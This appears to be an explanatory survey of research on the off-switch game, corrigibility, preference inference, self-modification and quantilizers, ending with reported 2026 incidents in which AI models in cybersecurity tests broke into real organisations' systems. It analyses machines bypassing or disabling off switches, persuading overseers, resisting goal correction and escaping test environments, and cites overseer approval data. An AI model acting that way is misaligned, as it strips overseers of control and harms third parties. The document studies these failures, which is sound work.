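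In the original game, asking the human and obeying the answer are the same thing, because a perfect human's answer settles the question and the machine would choose to obey it anyway. So the analogy with Good's theorem holds there, but it fails once the human's answer can mislead. An assistant that listens to every objection and then does what it had planned would satisfy Good's theorem, but it would be no safer than one that never asked.

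### The mistaken human and the machine's prior

Neth considers the objection that the assistant is right not to defer in these cases, because obeying Alice's "no" would make her worse off if it is likely enough to be a mistake. Similarly, the car should not stop whenever the toddler presses the button. Neth agrees that the assistant acts rationally given its beliefs, and that its conduct looks acceptable from outside if its prior about Alice's wishes is reasonable.

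The off-switch game was attractive because people find it very hard to write down a reward function that captures what they want, and an uncertain machine that defers to a perfect human makes this unnecessary. If signals can mislead, however, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, which the designers have to supply. Neth presumes that a correct prior is as hard to specify as a correct reward function.

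Neth argues that even if machines nearly always defer, a single exception could be catastrophic if the machine's action is irreversible. In an example he takes from Russell, a machine is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange permanently, and carries it out without asking. He also sees no reason to expect exceptions to be rare, since people often send misleading signals about their preferences. Such signals put ε above zero, but the frequency of exceptions also depends on how confident machines are. By the table's figures, a 2% error rate would stop the two more confident assistants from asking but not the least confident one, so the exceptions would come mainly from very confident machines.

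This confidence is harmless only if it is justified. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it goes well and −1,000 if it ends in disaster, and the human errs 2% of the time. A machine that puts the chance of disaster at 1% calculates an expected value of −0.1 for acting and about 9.5 for deferring, so it defers. A machine that puts the chance at one in 10,000 calculates about 9.9 for acting and about 9.8 for deferring, so it acts. If the true chance is 1%, the overconfident machine loses about 9.6 on average by not deferring. The human is equally competent in both cases and would have vetoed 98% of the disasters.

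## Overseers who know less than the machine, or whom it misjudges

The original off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows what the action is worth to her. Even a perfectly rational human may not know this, for example because she can't tell what a program her assistant wants to run will do.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the human rational but let the human and the machine each see only part of a randomly chosen state of the world. The machine can then act, defer or switch itself off, as usual. The two share one payoff, there is no penalty for deferring, and both know the rules. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

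### The file-deletion game

A user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant gets the code from another agent. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running it has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

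| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she allows it. The expected payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

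The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and deferring only on modern code. Legacy code then earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. The user still refuses modern code on version 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The expected payoff is 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The two plans differ only for legacy code on version 1.0, where asking gets a refusal and running the code without asking earns 3.

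The original proof fails at its second step, where the human allows every action worth 0 or more to her and refuses the rest. A user on version 1.0 wants to allow legacy code and refuse modern code, but she can't tell the two requests apart.

### When the machine knows nothing extra

Garber and colleagues call one party's observations redundant if they carry no information about the state beyond what the other party's observations carry. They prove that if the machine's observations are redundant, some optimal pair of policies has the machine always defer to the human, and if the human's are redundant, some optimal pair has the machine never defer.

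In the original game the machine has no information of its own, so the first half of this result covers it. The human only has to know what the machine knows, although the original theorem suggested that she had to know everything. That condition was hidden in the definition of the game, and it is least likely to hold for the machines people most want to be able to switch off, powerful ones with more sensors and faster computation than their overseers.

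Communication can restore the condition. If the assistant could send the word "legacy" or "modern" with its request, the user would know everything relevant, and always deferring would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. They would get the same payoff if the user told the assistant her version number and it then decided alone. Garber and colleagues prove in general that a machine that can report its whole observation can always defer without lowering the payoff, and that the machine never needs to defer if the human can report hers. Since both arrangements earn the same shared payoff, it gives no reason to choose between them, though only the first keeps a person in charge.

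### More information, less deference

It seems natural that informing the human a little better would make the machine defer a little more. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail. In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

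If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best to defer on both types. She refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, which look the same to her, and allows the code on 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. She still refuses on 1.0 but allows the code on 1.1, because a gain of 3 with type B outweighs a loss of 2 with type A. Deferring to her on type A code used to prevent that loss of 2, but now it only prevents a gain of 1 on version 1.0. The AI's best plan is to run type A without asking and defer only on type B, for a payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always deferring.

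The payoff rose, as it must, because better information never lowers the best achievable payoff, a result Garber and colleagues derive from an earlier theorem in game theory. They find no such rule for deference. In some games an assistant defers less after it loses information, and in others it defers less after it gains the ability to send messages. In one game they construct, adding a single message to the assistant's vocabulary takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. The effect persists even when the user ignores what the assistant's behaviour reveals and judges only from her own observation. For such a user, extra information can even lower the payoff.

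Garber and colleagues argue that the assistant's behaviour in these examples may be wrong even though it serves the user's interest by her own measure, because a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, including, perhaps, being asked. They leave open how often such examples occur outside a constructed table, and their game lasts only one round.

### Learning from orders

The machine in these games has a correct model of the human, but in practice it has to build one from what she does. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that receives a series of orders and may follow each one or do something else. The human's reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how much dirt it removes and how much noise it makes. She knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from her orders.

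Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's orders are always best for her true preference weights, and the robot discards any weights under which one of her orders would have been a mistake, so all the weights it still considers support obeying. If she sometimes errs, the robot still gradually learns her weights, and in the limit it obeys only the orders that are right. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders, so they see blind obedience as a real drawback.

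That argument for disobedience assumes that the robot's model of the human is right, and they examine two ways the model can be wrong. The first is a wrong estimate of β, which measures how unreliable her choices are. This does no harm to a robot that picks the weights under which her orders are most probable. The probability of her orders depends only on the weights divided by β, so an error in β multiplies every estimated weight by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The error can harm the best possible robot, which combines the orders with its prior beliefs, because β determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

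The second error is a wrong list of features. In simulations, robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed too often but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Robots missing some features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than if they had obeyed blindly.

Missing features can make the cleaning robot disobey its owner. Suppose its model scores rooms only on dirt, and the kitchen is the dirtiest, the bathroom the cleanest and the hall in between. She orders it to clean the hall because guests are coming, which the model doesn't account for. The kitchen scores highest if she likes removing dirt, and the bathroom does if she dislikes it. No weight on dirt puts the hall first, so the robot disobeys however many times she repeats the order.

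Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model lacks a feature. A robot that picks the most probable weights should agree with almost any order if it is the first one it receives, because a single order rarely conflicts with every possible set of weights. So the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If the answer is often no, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

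### An error in the sign

The test can catch only errors that make early orders look strange. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what another kind of error can do. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models to which the off-switch game belongs.)

A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes what the human wants. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. She gives an order before the robot acts, and a working robot learns θ from it and chooses the better action.

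One robot in ten has a programming error and believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both figures are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. She loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to her expected payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so her expected payoff cannot be positive however she gives orders.

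Carey then adds an off switch that the overseer can use after the robot has started on the risky action and before any harm occurs. The faulty robot still carries on, because it values carrying on at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and stopping at 0. It is uncertain what she wants, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommended, and it knows that she errs less than 1% of the time. But because it calculates that she should want it to carry on whether θ is 0 or 1, it can only interpret her instruction to stop as a mistake. The original theorem gives a machine a strict reason to defer only if it thinks the action might be harmful, and this robot is certain that it isn't.

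A robot hard-wired to stop on command does better. The human orders the safe action and uses the switch to stop the robot if it takes the risky one. This policy yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The gain disappears if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch, because a faulty robot will take that route.

Carey tries two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, fails because it leads working robots to shut themselves down too. The second gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch would reduce the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole reward function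 and prior being free of errors.

### How accurate the model of the human must be

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the effect of errors milder than a flipped sign in inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of preferences from behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose optimally, are noisily rational, or give up some reward for more varied behaviour. They point out that human data differ detectably from data generated by these models.

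In their framework, a person with reward function R* behaves according to some rule g, so an observer sees g(R*). The algorithm assumes a different rule f and settles on a reward function R for which f(R) equals g(R*). The assumption f is robust to g if every such R is close enough to R*. In the 2023 paper, "close enough" means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, so a small error counts the same as a large one. The later paper by Skalse and Abate, which found that mild errors in f can cause very large errors in R, uses a graded distance. Comparing the reward values directly would not work, because multiplying every reward by 100 changes the values a lot without changing the ranking, and two reward functions with tiny values can be numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders.

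A robot can infer the wrong preferences if it misjudges how patient its owner is. Suppose she values a quick tidy today at 1 and a deep clean at 2, but the deep clean takes ten days and she discounts the future by 10% a day. The deep clean is now worth 2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.70 to her, so she usually picks the tidy. A robot that correctly models her as noisily rational, but assumes a discount of 1% a day, will solve v × 0.99^10 = 0.70 and conclude that she values a finished deep clean at 0.77. If it can later provide either one immediately, it will choose the tidy, although she would prefer the deep clean. Unlike an error in β, an error in the discount rate doesn't change all the inferred rewards by the same factor.

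*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews the possible remedies. Some researchers have added findings from psychology to the models, such as people's sensitivity to risk, and one experimental study found that a more accurate model reduces the error in the inferred reward. Others try to learn the model of behaviour from data. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an algorithm that learns both preferences and the model from one person's behaviour, and favours simple explanations, will always have degenerate solutions available. Even a perfect model leaves some ambiguity, because several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

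### When asking has a price

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) drops the earlier assumption that asking the human a question takes no time or effort. The human needs time and thought to consider a proposal, and the machine has to wait for the answer. A rational machine therefore asks only if the answer is worth more than the interruption.

In the original game's hotel example, asking Alice was worth 8 more than booking at once when the assistant was unsure, but only 0.5 more when it was more confident. If each question lowers Alice's payoff by 1 through lost time and annoyance, the unsure assistant still asks and the more confident one books without asking, even though Alice never makes a mistake. Freedman and Gleave don't think this is always bad. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless, and a robot that sometimes acts unasked may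 still stop when told to. They suggest treating such behaviour as nearly open to correction.

Asking the human becomes a greater burden when the game has many rounds. People judge long plans badly, so Freedman and Gleave suggest having the human approve small, simple steps, but the number of questions then grows with the length of the task. A commenter under their post doubts that small steps are easier to judge, since nobody could safely approve the individual bits that a machine sends over the internet. The same commenter argues that a human's irrationality is mostly harmless if the machine knows exactly how she is irrational, and that the real danger is the machine having a wrong model of her.

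Repetition causes another problem. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the human answers the machine's first proposal by telling it to switch off. The machine learns that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to propose others, so it does better by staying on and doing nothing for a round than by switching off. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human answer "wait", which rejects the action without ending the game. The human then has a reason to tell the machine to switch off only if they want it off.

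### How people respond to requests from agents

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, ask for permission many times a day, so researchers can now measure how people oversee them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. On its own, this is weak evidence of careless oversight, because most requests are harmless and the same users reject 39% of the plans it submits.

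In a more informative, controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

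In the off-switch game, a machine bypasses a human who blocks more value than she saves. To apply that rule to these rates, suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that people also refuse 3% of harmless commands, as the 97% approval rate suggests. Even if asking takes no time or effort, a dangerous command must then do at least about 220 times as much harm as a harmless one does good for asking to be worthwhile. With the refusal rate after 50 prompts, the figure is about 600. Deleting a company's database would easily do that much harm, but many smaller mistakes wouldn't.

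People without a software background were more careful in an experiment with 113 participants, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. The rate ranged from 21% for a public post saying the user was travelling to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals are probably not errors, since a person may be glad of a call she didn't request.

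Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excess actions they were asked about. Overall, about 60% of the excess actions went ahead in this group. Yan recruited part of the group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one.

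Scrutiny may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code changes in public software projects, by 400 people who had each done at least ten. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient across the board. The study did not measure the code's quality directly, and if the agents improved, some of the extra approval was deserved.

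How well overseers catch errors depends heavily on whether they can see them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases after running generic tests that could not have revealed them.

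Sometimes even a careful overseer has no way to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, often to escape hundreds of prompts a session. In 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. A perfectly rational user would face the same difficulty here as in the file-deletion game. Turning off prompts is common. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it even more freedom.

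These measurements are a problem for any machine that learns what people want from what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. The noisily rational model does not allow for this. Whatever the value of β, it implies that people allow a harmful action less than half the time, but Anthropic's testers allowed one 86% of the time. A machine using this model would infer that the dangerous commands were worth about +1.85β to the testers, since 1/(1 + e^−1.85) ≈ 0.86. Like Carey's faulty robot, it would get the sign wrong and have no reason to ask again.

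## A fixed list of possible actions

In the off-switch game a machine can act, defer or switch itself off, and the proof that it defers compares deferring with only the other two moves. Phrases such as "for every action" and "no policy is better" refer only to the actions the modeller included. The proof therefore does not show that other actions are harmful, useless or impossible.

When a new action is added to the list, the old best action stays best only if the new one is worth no more to the agent. The cleaning robot could earn at most 8 in ten moves, because its list contained only moves between rooms. Suppose the robot can also tip over the kitchen bin, and the extra dirt raises the kitchen's reward from 0.8 to 1. Going to the kitchen, tipping the bin and staying there earns 0.8 + 0.8 + 8 × 1 = 9.6. The old proof is still correct for the old list, but the best policy now makes the kitchen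 dirtier.

### Moves missing from the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out one possible move. In the game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If the machine had another source, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

In the hotel example, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, and asking her is worth 18 if she always decides correctly. No other way of deciding can be worth more, because 18 is the value of booking exactly the hotels she would like. An assistant that learned her tastes perfectly from her old reviews could also reach 18, so deferring would still be a best move, but no longer the only one.

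The theorem is less robust if Alice errs. If 10% of her answers are wrong, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 15.4. Booking at once is worth 10, so an assistant with only the original three moves still defers. Now suppose the assistant can also read her reviews, which predict her wishes with a 5% error rate. Disabling the switch, reading the reviews and then deciding is worth 16.7, so the assistant does that. If it left the switch on after favourable reviews, Alice's mistaken vetoes would lose more value than her correct ones saved.

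The list also leaves out persuasion. In the game, the machine's proposal has a fixed form, but a real assistant chooses its words. The confident assistant thinks the hotel is worth something from −10 to 90. If 2% of Alice's answers are wrong, asking is worth 39.68 and booking at once is worth 40. If the assistant can phrase its request so that she always agrees, asking is also worth 40. The assistant now defers in the game's sense, but Alice's answer no longer depends on what she wants.

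Persuasion might also change what she wants. If the payoff is what the booking is worth to her after the conversation, an assistant that can teach her to love expensive hotels is guaranteed 60, compared with the 18 it gets by asking.

### Actions that change the agent

An agent with arms, or with access to the computer it runs on, can usually alter itself. The embedded models let the environment rewrite the agent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes a smaller change, keeping the boundary between agent and environment but adding self-modification to the action set. With each action, the agent both does something in the world and chooses the policy that will pick its next action. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, which determines its next policy.

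Whether an agent uses these actions depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three possibilities:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on making its choices.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function, and takes into account that the policy it installs will make its later choices.

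Suppose the cleaning robot is in the kitchen, which is worth 0.8 a move, and discounts the future by 10% a move. If it stays there, its whole future is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. It can replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a value of 1, and it would then have no reason to prefer any room. Suppose it would then settle in the bathroom, which is worth 0.2 a move by its original utility function.

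| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 2.6 |

The hedonistic robot replaces its goal, and only the realistic robot has a reason to keep it. The ignorant robot doesn't care whether its goal changes, so it may ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on the assumption that their actions can never affect them are typically ignorant in this sense, which is the weakness behind the anvil problem.

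The definition that does the work is the realistic agent's value for an action a after a history h:

$$Q_t(h\,a) = E\big[\,u_t(h\,a\,e) + \gamma\,V_t^{\pi'}(h\,a\,e)\,\big].$$

Here e is the next percept, u_t is the agent's current utility function, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. The action a installs the policy π′, and V_t^{π′} is the value of everything that follows under π′, still measured by u_t. Replacing u_t with the future utility function gives the hedonistic agent, and replacing π′ with the present policy gives the ignorant one.

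Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. If the agent installed a policy that would act worse after some percept, that action would be worth less than keeping the first policy, because every percept has some probability in the model. This contradicts the assumption that the agent chose the best action. Hibbard had already shown that such an agent will not modify itself if it does so only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their result holds however the agent breaks ties.

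The theorem also requires the agent to know which actions modify it and what they do. A robot that doesn't realise what a repair program will change is in the same position as the ignorant robot. The environment must also respond only to what the agent does, never to how it has modified itself. Suppose the owner reads the robot's code every evening and, if the robot prefers the kitchen, locks it in a cupboard, where the reward is 0. If the robot switched to preferring the hall, it would earn 0.5 a move by its old standards, so a realistic robot would change its goal.

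The added actions change only the agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out a chess-playing agent altering the chess program so that it reports wins, which would be reward tampering.

Designers don't always want an agent's goal to be stable. If they specified the utility function wrongly and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. An agent whose utility function is meant to change as it learns about people will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. And an agent that explores even when this lowers its expected utility may remove its own tendency to explore.

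### Agents that choose slightly wrong

The theorem also assumes perfect maximisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same actions and replace the perfect agent with an ε-optimiser, whose choices may cost it up to ε in expected discounted utility. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the most the whole future can be worth is 1/(1 − γ). They prove that by step t the expected loss, compared with going back to the first policy, can be as large as

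$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

When the agent chooses at step 1, it discounts a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1)δ. It tolerates a loss of ε at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), capped at the value of the whole future.

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the limit on the loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.13 at step 25 and about 1.7 at step 50. From step 67 it is 10, the total value available. For example, the agent could install a policy that works perfectly for 66 steps and earns nothing afterwards. Discounted to step 1, the loss is 0.9^66 × 10 ≈ 0.0096, which is within the agent's tolerance. Without self-modification, the same decision procedure would choose again at step 67 and accept a loss of at most 0.01 from that point on.

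Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With the same ε, the agent can lose everything by step 9 if γ is 0.5, but not until step 918 if γ is 0.99.

Errors of knowledge don't grow this way. Tětek and colleagues show that a perfect maximiser whose utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any time, whether or not it can modify itself. In the example, this bound is 0.2. An agent whose probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 loses at most about 1.65. Such an agent never installs a successor it considers worse, so its nearly correct knowledge survives each modification.

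These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do this badly. If people really discount the future at the rate γ, the agent causes them a loss of at most ε. The decline matters if designers added the discount only to make the calculation manageable.

Tětek and colleagues list their assumptions, which is rare in this literature. These include that nobody can correct the agent from outside, and that self-modification happens through special actions, separate from what the agent does in the world. They note that when an agent is part of its world, it is unclear what counts as a self-modification. Leaving "edit your own code" off the list of possible actions is therefore weak protection, because a machine may achieve the same result by influencing its operator or exploiting its own bugs.

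### Sampling from trusted actions

Nobody can list everything a capable machine might do, so another approach is to let the machine choose only among actions that people have reason to trust. Everitt and Hutter selected permitted actions with a rule about reward forecasts. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she then worked, presented in 2015. It starts from a trusted distribution D over actions, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of D, and picks at random from that part. If q is 1, the machine imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to the actions in D.

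Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property behind the guarantee. The part that the quantilizer keeps has a total probability of q under D, so scaling it up to 1 divides each probability by q. Every other action gets 0. The probability Q(a) that the quantilizer takes an action a is therefore at most D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

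$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of sampling from D. This bound is useful because designers don't have to know c. It holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of.

Suppose human cleaners flood the flat in one session out of 10,000, and a flood does 1,000 units of harm. The average harm is then 0.1 per session. The robot's utility function scores each session by how clean the floor is, and a flood happens to get the top score. The other scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

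| q | Average score | Chance of a flood | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.0001 | about 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

Going from imitation to q = 0.1 nearly doubles the score and multiplies the harm by ten. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 multiplies the harm by ten again but adds only 0.045 to the score.

No strategy that satisfies the bound for every kind of harm achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a strategy took some action a with probability above D(a)/q, the bound would fail for a harm that came from that action alone. The best strategy therefore gives the top-ranked actions the maximum probability, D(a)/q, as a quantilizer does.

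### Where the quantilizer's bound stops

The bound applies only to actions that D sometimes takes. Carey proves that if a strategy gives any probability to an action that D never takes, its performance has no lower bound, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about that action. This problem affects many methods that combine imitation with optimisation. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a robot arm, each exact action has probability 0 under D, so any method that picks one definite action has no guarantee.

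A true quantilizer takes only actions that D could produce, but a trained one might take others. Carey notes that developers have just samples from D, and that training only approximates the quantilizer. If the trained robot does something that no cleaner ever did, we can't use the cleaners' safety record to bound the harm.

The harm of each action must also be fixed in advance, regardless of who takes it or how often. Suppose cleaners leave the front door open in 1% of sessions, and each open door does an average harm of 1 because burglars can't predict it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may leave the door open in up to 10% of sessions. If burglars notice the pattern and the average harm of an open door rises to 50, the expected harm per session can rise from 0.01 to 5, a factor of 500 rather than 10.

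Repetition causes similar trouble, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a strong cleaning product damages the pipes only if somebody uses it six days in a row. Cleaners choose it at random one day in ten, so the chance that they use it on all six days is one in a million. If the product makes up the top tenth of the ranking, a quantilizer that chooses afresh each day uses it every day and is certain to damage the pipes. Treating the six days as a single action would again limit the increase in risk to a factor of ten, but the robot would then score lower on cleaning.

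Finally, c(a) is never negative, so an action's hidden effects can be bad but not good. Carey drops this condition and finds that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Suppose cleaners often open the windows, which prevents mould, and often polish the floor, which makes people slip. If the utility function includes neither effect and the two cancel out on average, D looks harmless. A quantilizer that ranks polishing high and opening the windows low would still make people slip but would no longer prevent mould.

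Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the score given to the agent was a poor stand-in for the real goal. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers achieved more of the real goal than the maximiser in all three games. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three to meet the theorem's conditions.

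### Misjudging the options a person had

A machine that learns from people needs a list of their possible actions as well as a list of its own. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* opens with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper one beside it. If a robot assumes she saw both, it will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

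Suppose the robot thinks a shopper is equally likely to value the flashy packet one unit more than the plain one or one unit less. It assumes she is noisily rational, with β equal to 1, and chooses between both packets. She would then buy the flashy one with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. After she buys it five times, the robot's odds are about 148 to 1 that she likes flashy packaging. But if she never noticed the plain packet, both hypotheses predict her purchases equally well, and the odds should still be even.

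The same error can occur in the off-switch game. A machine can learn from the lack of an objection only if the human could have objected. Suppose the hotel assistant waits for Alice's answer and treats silence as consent, but her phone is out of battery. It will conclude that the booking is worth between 0 and 60, or 30 on average, although the true average is still 10.

The researchers simulated a person demonstrating a route across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferring her preferences from that route. They sorted the robot's mistakes by whether the best route was available to her and by how the list of routes available to her compared with the list the robot attributed to her. Regret here is the reward the robot loses by using the wrong list.

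| Best route available to | List attributed to her | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| The person, and on the robot's list | Too short | 0.04 |
| The person, and on the robot's list | Too long | −0.04 |
| The person, and on the robot's list | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Not the person, but on the robot's list | Too long | 0.228 |
| Not the person, but on the robot's list | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

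The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's route. The top two rows have opposite signs because, if she would demonstrate the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one.

The last row is so bad because her choice can be the worst item on the robot's list. In one case, both routes available to her were poor, and she picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted long routes and lava.

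The paper suggests that designers err on the side of attributing too many options to the person, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. The practice still isn't safe, since a long list that included a best route the person never had caused a mean regret of 0.228. A small, realistic bias caused more regret, 0.666, when the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and the robot did not know this. The lists in the table were random, so the averages don't show how often each mistake would occur with real people. Another mistake, leaving out an action that the person then takes, is easy for the robot to detect.

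### Test environments connected to the internet

In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity tests had relied on a wrong list of the actions a model could take. These tests ask a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers assumed that the environment was sealed, so the model could attack only systems that were part of the exercise. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look.

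Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that ran the environment knew about the connection. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

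The list omitted an action and was also wrong about what the listed actions did, because commands the testers had described as attacks on simulated machines were attacks on real ones. Other precautions depended on the same assumption. Because the tests measure what a model can do, Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring it uses for public releases, and relied on containment instead. It believes the filters and monitoring would have blocked the behaviour.

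The models had the same false description of their situation but handled evidence against it differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the systems were real, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic's first report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic later signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

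Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had got out of an isolated test environment through a flaw nobody knew about. In that case, there was no open connection for a more careful configuration check to find.

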